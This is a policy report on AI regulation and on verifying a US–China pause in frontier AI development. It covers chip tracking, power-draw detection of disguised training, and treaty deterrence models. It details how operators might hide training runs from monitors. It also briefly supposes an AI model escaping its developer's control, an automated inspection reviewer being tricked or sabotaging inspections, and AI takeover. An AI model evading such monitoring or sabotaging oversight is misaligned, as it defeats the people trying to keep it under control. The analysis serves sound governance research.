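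New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. These rules may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Leading the Future's donors want Congress to replace those laws with a single national standard.

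The federal government's strongest tool so far is export control, which officials used against Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. It can stop a company from giving foreigners access, and a company that cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to shut everyone out. But Congress designed export controls to keep technology from other countries, so they are poorly suited to a model that might escape its developer's control at home.

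Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, agreeing to internal and external reviews. The accord gives the government no new powers because it is neither a statute nor a regulation, so no official can fine a company for skipping a review or order it to stop work after a bad one. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an outside review, but it could not use the accord to require a review.

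Congress could make such reviews compulsory. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would keep advanced AI systems off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes in both houses to override his veto.

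## How a pause in AI development could be verified

To verify a pause in AI development, inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for, whether researchers are still working on forbidden methods, and whether companies are withholding finished models. Nobody can detect a training run from another continent the way seismologists can detect a nuclear test. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the image doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

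Most proposals start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

### Lessons from nuclear inspection

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that writers on AI verification often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both hard to make, so inspectors could count chips in much the same way.

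The comparison with uranium has limits. Inspectors can find uranium particles years later, but a chip keeps no similar trace of the work it has done. Businesses of all kinds have legitimate uses for AI chips, and an operator can switch them from permitted to forbidden work by running a different program. Verifying a pause therefore requires checking how chips are used as well as counting them.

AI inspectors who visited only declared data centres could miss secret work elsewhere, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was regularly checking its declared material. Many governments later gave the agency broader rights to look for undeclared work.

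The 1987 missile treaty is a more encouraging precedent. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different warhead arrangement. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without learning how the warheads worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can yet show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors checking a pause would have an easier task, though, because they would only need to know whether training had taken place.

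### How small a site could break the limit

Many proposed agreements limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals that would forbid training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The 10²⁴ limit comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

The number of chips a violator would need is

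N = C / (s × u × t),

where C is the limit, s is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed that training achieves, and t is the time available. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the top speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The newer H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, is about three times as fast, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the results are as follows.

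| Limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in one year | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | About 79,000 | About 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | About 790 | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | About 79 | 3 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could concentrate on the world's largest data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than that. With a limit of 10²⁴, even a site drawing 0.1 megawatts could exceed the limit within a year, and the same estimate puts 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size. Most of them probably contain few AI chips, but inspectors would have to check. The estimate also leaves out computers in buildings not labelled as data centres.

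A longer pause is harder to verify, because a site that has two years to reach the limit needs half as many chips as a site that has one. Better algorithms have a similar effect. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to prevent the training of equally capable models. The smallest site able to reach the limit would then have about 100 chips instead of 790.

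The table also shows how often inspectors would have to visit. At a limit of 10²⁵, a site with 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in a month, so an inspector who visited every three months might arrive long after it had ended.

### Where the chips are

Governments could begin by declaring their chips. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start immediately if they let inspectors in. These inspections would provide good evidence about declared sites but none about secret ones. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

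Supply-chain records help account for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could probably track most new chips to their destinations. If tracking failed, governments could stop chip production.

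Tracking new chips does not locate the ones already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A single owner with a million chips as fast as H100s could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in a month. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, but nobody can be sure of that from public records.

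Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish where it is or who uses it. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the investigation was still under way in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That month the US government ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. The investigation has taken more than two years, far longer than a forbidden training run might last.

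Satellites can search for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. Large data centres need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size, while smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an automated search of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Electricity companies' records can also reveal a large, steady load, but factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

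Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. They do not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is hiding them. Verifying a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP or lower therefore depends mainly on tracking chips, because physical searches would miss many sites that could exceed it.

Future chips could help verify their location. A chip would reply to signals from several servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal only the chip's general location, which governments might find easier to accept than a visit from inspectors. But each chip would have to identify itself with a secret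 key, and inspectors could trust the reply only if nobody had extracted the key.

### What the known chips are doing

The operator of a declared site could record every job its chips run. If inspectors confirmed that permitted jobs accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

Inspectors could check the record by re-running a small random sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. Each check would give them another chance to find a false record, just as each missile flight gave monitors another chance to recognise a test programme.

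Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of how many records it kept. The trusted cluster needed for these checks does not exist yet. The same AI job can also give slightly different results when it runs twice, so inspectors would have to distinguish these harmless differences from signs of a false record.

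The operator must also be unable to rewrite its records later. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short code that identifies data without revealing them, of everything passing through it. The operator would keep the data and the inspectors would keep the hashes, so comparing the two would expose any later alteration. Each side could watch what the other's equipment transmitted. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet built one. The device is meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work, and would not directly detect the work itself.

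Researchers have tested ways to tell from a chip's behaviour whether it is training a model or serving users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses the inspector's own probe on the power supply of a single chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that chips already report, and its test set included 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that methods of these two kinds have reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. They did much worse against some previously unseen disguises, with detection falling to 43 per cent in the worst case.

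Kimpson recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so he did not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. He measured the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew over 23.4 hours. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. It detected all 188 hidden training sessions in a continuous test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

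These are impressive results for one chip running a small model. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips, which seems feasible because a large training run uses many chips at once. The method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that if those recordings included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

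Reinforcement learning would be harder to distinguish from serving users, because a model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. Kimpson did not include reinforcement learning in his experiment.

Kimpson and colleagues examined how much computing a chip does, rather than what kind. With power readings alone, they could not rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's full capacity in its declared mode. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under matching conditions and restrict the chip in other ways, the uncertainty fell to about 6 per cent of capacity. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent of full capacity would be enough for 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. Power meters are therefore useful for checking other evidence, but they are not enough on their own to enforce a low computing limit at a very large site.

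Limiting the connections between chips may be simpler than working out what the chips are computing. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still send text to users, but not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model across thousands of chips. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart found this approach especially promising and thought it would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limits would become less effective if developers learned to train large models over slower connections, which would also let them combine several small sites to train one model.

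Chips could also be used to certify what computations they have run. Some already have features that allow only approved software to start or that isolate a program from the rest of the system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest that such features could eventually leave inspectors with the least uncertainty. But a government would first have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and it might have to replace many existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe placing a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that many such proposals need tamper-resistant monitoring systems that did not yet exist.

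If nobody trusts the monitoring, governments can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the chips could no longer serve users, which would make a pause far more expensive. Gan argues that an agreement can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Better monitoring therefore catches cheats and also lets countries keep the income from their existing models, which gives them more reason to stay in the agreement.

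### Whether forbidden research continues

A pause that covered only large training runs would leave researchers free to improve algorithms. They could then build much better models as soon as the pause ended, or during it with fewer chips. Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance.

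Experiments are much harder to find than training runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

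Monitoring AI researchers could help verify a pause, because they are relatively easy to find. Scher thinks those able to advance the most powerful models probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, place full-time auditors in their companies and review their experiment logs. American nuclear power plants have similarly had resident government inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff.

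Governments could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These incentives would need little preparation, but governments could not count on quick results. The Soviet biological weapons programme had dozens of facilities, yet it took more than fourteen years after the treaty it violated came into force for a laboratory director to defect and describe it.

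Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as largely independent layers of verification. This may overstate the protection they give together, because a small team of loyal researchers who can keep a secret from their colleagues can probably also keep it in an interview.

The right to inspect is of little use if governments are reluctant to exercise it. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection at short notice at any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever done so. Scher proposes international search warrants for AI research, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. This might make a demand less of a diplomatic insult, though a government would still have to make it.

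Inspectors may also be able to detect secret research when someone tries to use its results. A group might discover a better training method on a few chips but need a large data centre to exploit it. Reviewers, or an AI system working for them, could search the code of every training run at the monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared computing power and methods do not explain. An unexplained improvement could justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because researchers still cannot accurately predict how capable a training run will make a model.

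Rules could reduce forbidden research even where inspectors could not detect it. Scher estimates that making such research a crime might cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It also applies to private researchers, whereas a government running a secret project would presumably protect its staff from prosecution.

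Interviews and whistleblowers could become much less useful once AI systems can do most of the research, because a secret project would then need few human experts. Some proposed agreements would let companies keep serving existing models, including any that are already good at research. Scher suggests that automated filters could check users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden work. The filters would have to cover nearly all the chips able to run such models, users might disguise their requests, and many people would object to a government reading their conversations. A pause would be easier to verify if governments agreed to it before AI systems could do this research without human experts.

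### Whether a finished model is really withheld

The public can easily see whether a company has put a model on sale, but it is much harder to see whether the company is using the model itself. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, for example, outsiders could not tell how much the company's staff continued to use it.

Because a finished model is easy to copy, inspectors could never be certain that a company had deleted every copy. They would do better to check that no monitored chip was running the model, since it can do nothing until someone runs it. Inspectors might also check a company's claim that its internal research uses only a particular model that has passed certain tests, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Amodo develops verification tools and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

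Cryptographers are working on ways to prove which model produced an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which two servers run the same request, and at least one is assumed to be honest. If their answers differ, a referee narrows down the dispute to find the correct one. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halved the disputed part, the referee would need about 40 steps for a model with a trillion parameters. The method applies to finished models, and the paper treats proofs about training as a separate problem.

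Such a proof would show that an approved model gave a particular answer, but the withheld model could still be running on other chips, so inspectors would need a complete account of what the company's chips were doing. They might also want to test the withheld model before its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of a chip, where neither side could see the other's secrets or substitute a different model. But current chips might not resist an attack by a powerful state.

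### Inspections that expose secrets

An inspector with full access to a developer's systems could steal the code and weights of its models. For a leading model, these are worth billions of dollars, and a rival that obtained them could skip years of work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, treats this conflict between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties of AI verification.

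In Gan's model, the follower advances partly by learning from the leader. Intrusive inspections could speed up that learning during the pause, so the leader has a good reason to refuse them. The follower may take the refusal as a sign that the leader is hiding something.

The missile inspectors' neutron measurements suggest a solution, because they let the inspectors answer one agreed question while learning little else. Hashes, network limits and power readings could do something similar for AI. Companies could also use an automated reviewer that told inspectors only whether the code contained forbidden work. Both governments would have to agree that the reviewer was reliable, and Scher warns that they would need to make sure nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the inspection.

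Harack and colleagues also point out that it is harder to prove that something didn't happen than to prove that it did. A company can show inspectors a permitted training run, but no country can show them every building where a secret run might be taking place. Governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept, which depends largely on how much they would lose if they were wrong.

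### What inspectors could use now

Very few of these methods are ready for use against a government that is determined to cheat.

| Readiness | Locating chips | Checking known chips | Checking research | Checking withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Counting, cameras, sales records, satellite searches for large sites | Switching chips off under inspection | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | Auditors with access to staff and systems |
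| Tested on a small scale | Automated searches of satellite images | Recognising training from current or chip measurements | Automated code review, so far mainly for bugs and security flaws | Proofs of which model gave an answer |
| Proposed | Chips that report their location securely | Hashing all network traffic, trusted clusters, tamper-proof cases | Reviewing every monitored training run for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |

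Researchers disagree about whether the methods in the first row are enough. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart also think that more access can often make up for missing technology, but they judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied would need years of development.

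Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company can give outsiders access to its offices and systems fairly quickly. But Anthropic chose those evaluators and didn't show them the details of how it builds models. It would probably be much more reluctant to admit auditors working for the Chinese government. Auditors at the major companies would also struggle to find a secret state project. Choussat and Khoja's plan is therefore more convincing for a short pause among known companies, at a time when a secret project would have trouble catching up, than for a long one.

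Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six layers of verification, each able to detect violations by itself, if engineers solve the remaining problems. Koopmanschap and Barten sound more pessimistic because they expect the search for hidden chips to fail as the limit on computing power falls. But Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens when a few hundred are enough to build a dangerous model. Both could be right if dangerous models continue to need very large data centres for some years.

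*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, sees uses for human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring infrastructure, but says that these methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It also calls for research on verification that both countries can trust, since a Chinese official would have little reason to accept readings from a device that only Americans had designed and tested.

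Perrigo (2026) reported in August, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, that a small group of engineers is already building such equipment. The most useful next step would probably be a trial at a working data centre in which one team tries to hide training and another tries to find it. Kimpson's experiment did not include an operator who kept adapting to the detector, as a government that wanted to cheat would.

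## A pause agreed between the United States and China: proposals, models and talks

Two groups have set out in detail what an agreement between the United States and China could contain. One proposal would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The other would let AI advance slowly, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The difficulty with both is that if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that breaks the agreement late can advance much faster than one that breaks it early.

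### A halt with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

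The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about 36 days at the speed assumed in the last section, so officials might have to approve a lot of ordinary university research. The coalition could change both limits, and it would probably have to lower them as algorithms improved.

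Governments would locate existing AI chips, bring them into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. Companies could keep running their current models. The draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including research on how to train large models on scattered chips.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first, though they could admit others. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to cooperate, and would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to. These measures would work much better against a small country than against either of the two leaders. If China cheated, only the United States could impose a serious penalty, and its main option would be to resume its own development.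 Iklé called this response "restoration", and it deters only a country that values the agreement.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody has the political will for such an agreement today. They also list its drawbacks, including losing useful AI abilities, giving up the American lead and exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction far too high.

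### Plan A: a slow advance and a five-year pause

The other design is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, American leaders choose wisely, while other governments follow their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove impractical when somebody works through how to carry them out.

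In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029. Each declares its computing power, and all new training stops while they negotiate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, they then take joint control of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that the other side can audit. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. Large numbers of these AIs then work on making more powerful systems safe. If they have not succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue.

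Companies would have to publish their algorithms, training methods and records of training runs, but would keep their models' weights secret because a hidden project could use them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that publication should help safety researchers, expose dangerous practices and let other companies catch up.

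The project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that held for the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI has counted, about 300,000 would stay hidden. Running together at the speed of H100s, those chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Because Plan A cannot count on preventing every large training run, it relies on keeping the legal projects so far ahead that a secret one would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan lets AI keep improving.

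The project's other reason is that treaties end. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project as saying that a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The project would find Plan S more attractive if it trusted a deal to last. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted longer than these examples, having been in force since 1963, but it permits underground testing, and a complete halt would leave AI developers no similar outlet.

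Under what the project calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, both countries are supposed to lose the computing power they have built since signing the deal if it fails. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The host countries would receive payments, jobs and a share of the profits. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them an encrypted "continue" message.

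Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. If they did, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### When inspection itself is a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals keep paying for arms races when both could save money by agreeing to stop. They answer that each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree, even if both want to.

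In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who could establish whether Iraq had disarmed could also learn where its leaders and remaining forces were. Iraq had good reason to fear that the United States would use the information to bomb them.

For AI, part of this problem is the theft of code and weights, which the inspection methods in the last section could make less likely. But a complete list of data centres could also be used to choose targets for an attack, and better technology does much less to reduce that risk.

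Plan A deliberately puts each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them, which goes further than revealing where the targets are. This may deter cheating, but Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests governments would also resist it most.

### How growing computing power uses up the time to respond

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long such an agreement could last. In his main example, one country is six months ahead when both stop, and the follower later restarts in secret. He asks how much time the leader has to find out and respond.

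The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own progress per month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning. Its speed is a + δG at first and slows towards a as there is less left to learn. If a stays constant, it draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Suppose the follower initially gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader, so that δG/a is 4. Catching up then takes about twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months for a lead of six. Gan sets up his full model to give the same 12 months.

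He then assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even while both countries comply. Research speed doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but a follower that breaks out later has more chips to close the same gap. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if it starts a year into the pause and to 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

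Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other fails to respond in time. A country caught in time ends up in a race. Compared with holding back, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. By the condition for deterrence in the first section, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, to deter cheating.

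If monitors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32 per cent,

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

When the window w is 12 months, m must be about 0.032, which means a discovery takes 31 months on average. A shorter window requires better monitoring.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Putting the two limits together gives

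w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race. By month 24, each country would get a payoff of 0.70 after paying for enough monitoring, compared with 1.0 from racing.

### Which assumptions drive the date

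Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. His variations are more useful because they show which assumptions the date depends on.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
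| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Learning from the leader supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress, instead of 81 | 2.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

In the example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheater could catch up. Safety research instead makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each country will pay for monitoring. The critical window then shrinks to 5.44 months.

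Gan's result also depends heavily on values that nobody can measure. In his model, a government that cares more about winning will abandon the agreement sooner. He counts survival as worth 1 and control of the future as worth another 4. Repeating his calculation with 6 instead of 4 gives a critical window of 8.63 months, which the follower's catch-up time reaches after only about a year.

A government might also want more than deterrence, because monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still let 68 per cent of secret advances succeed. Cutting that share to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2 from the start. Neither country would accept that cost, since the gain from cooperating is only 1.5.

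The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure to inspectors raised the effective cost by about three-quarters, cooperation would fail from the first day.

Gan also assumes that a country loses if its rival passes it even briefly. In his simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the 36 months overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final lead matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the date of 18.9 months is of little use.

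The threat to resume racing if the other country cheats becomes less credible as racing becomes more dangerous. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is about 80 per cent in the scenario behind his model. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing, so the follower has no reason to fear retaliation for cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and that cooperation ends in month 10.4.

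Plan A's deterrent might last through its five-year pause, because its computing power grows by only about 25 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. In Gan's model computing power quadruples every year, so the response window shrinks faster. But two other features of Plan A could weaken the deterrent. Plan A makes the two countries more alike, and Gan finds that near equals have less time to respond. It also pauses at a much higher level of AI, where research could move far faster once somebody restarted it.

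### Stored-up computing power

This last point is Tom Davidson's main criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Plan A also makes companies publish algorithms that they are not allowed to use, so a cheat could start using all of them at once.

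If one country cheats, the plan is to destroy its new data centres, but Davidson doubts this would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting the breach could be too long. The cheating country might copy its models elsewhere and send troops to defend its sites. Most seriously, the other country might decide not to act.

Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would hit back. Under Plan A, if America cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

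China would have another reason to hesitate, because the deal's failure could leave it further behind America. Each country keeps its older chips in storage, out of the rival's reach. Davidson calculates that China would have more than half as much computing power as America in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost all their newer chips. China might therefore also suspect American leaders of wanting the deal to fail.

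Thomas Larsen, one of the project's writers, acknowledges the problem. He says that building the data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and governments can rely on both the monitoring and the destruction. Davidson suggests starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and data centres, and improving AI slowly through software. Governments could easily add computing power later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to give up. In Gan's model, this approach would also stop the response window from shrinking.

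However, software is easier to steal than a data centre, and Davidson thinks AI that improves through more computing power would probably be easier to understand and control. He only slightly favours his own proposal. His case seems stronger than that, because Plan A needs governments to destroy much of their own wealth at short notice, and nothing in the history of arms control suggests they would.

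### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A pause would delay medicines and other inventions, and people would die before those medicines arrived. Scher and colleagues accept this but would let companies keep using existing models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI stopped improving today, businesses would spend the next 20 years finding uses for it, with effects comparable to those of the internet.

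Plan A promises much more, including economic growth of about 85 per cent a year by 2033. That figure rests on the assumption that AI and robots can replace almost all workers, so it will not reassure anyone who doubts this. People who expect weaker AI would lose less from a pause, but they also have less reason to want one.

Astral Codex Ten adds that delay has its own dangers, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while the world waits for safer AI. The essay concludes that a pause of decades might be worthwhile but one of centuries would not.

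Critics also worry about who would control AI during a pause. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present race is more dangerous in that respect. A council of two governments would decide what everyone else could build. Plan A is meant to spread power by letting many companies reach the same level and by showing the public which values developers train into their models. Kokotajlo argues that otherwise a few chief executives, or one president, could command a vast AI workforce.

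Davidson fears that this would help China too much. China would gain computing power and learn every American algorithm, and if the deal then collapsed, it might win the race and produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship. Someone who considers a takeover unlikely could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

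### Why China and other countries might refuse

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. An international system could expose their research, limit their armed forces and weaken the Communist Party's authority. Inspections that verify compliance would not make either side want an agreement.

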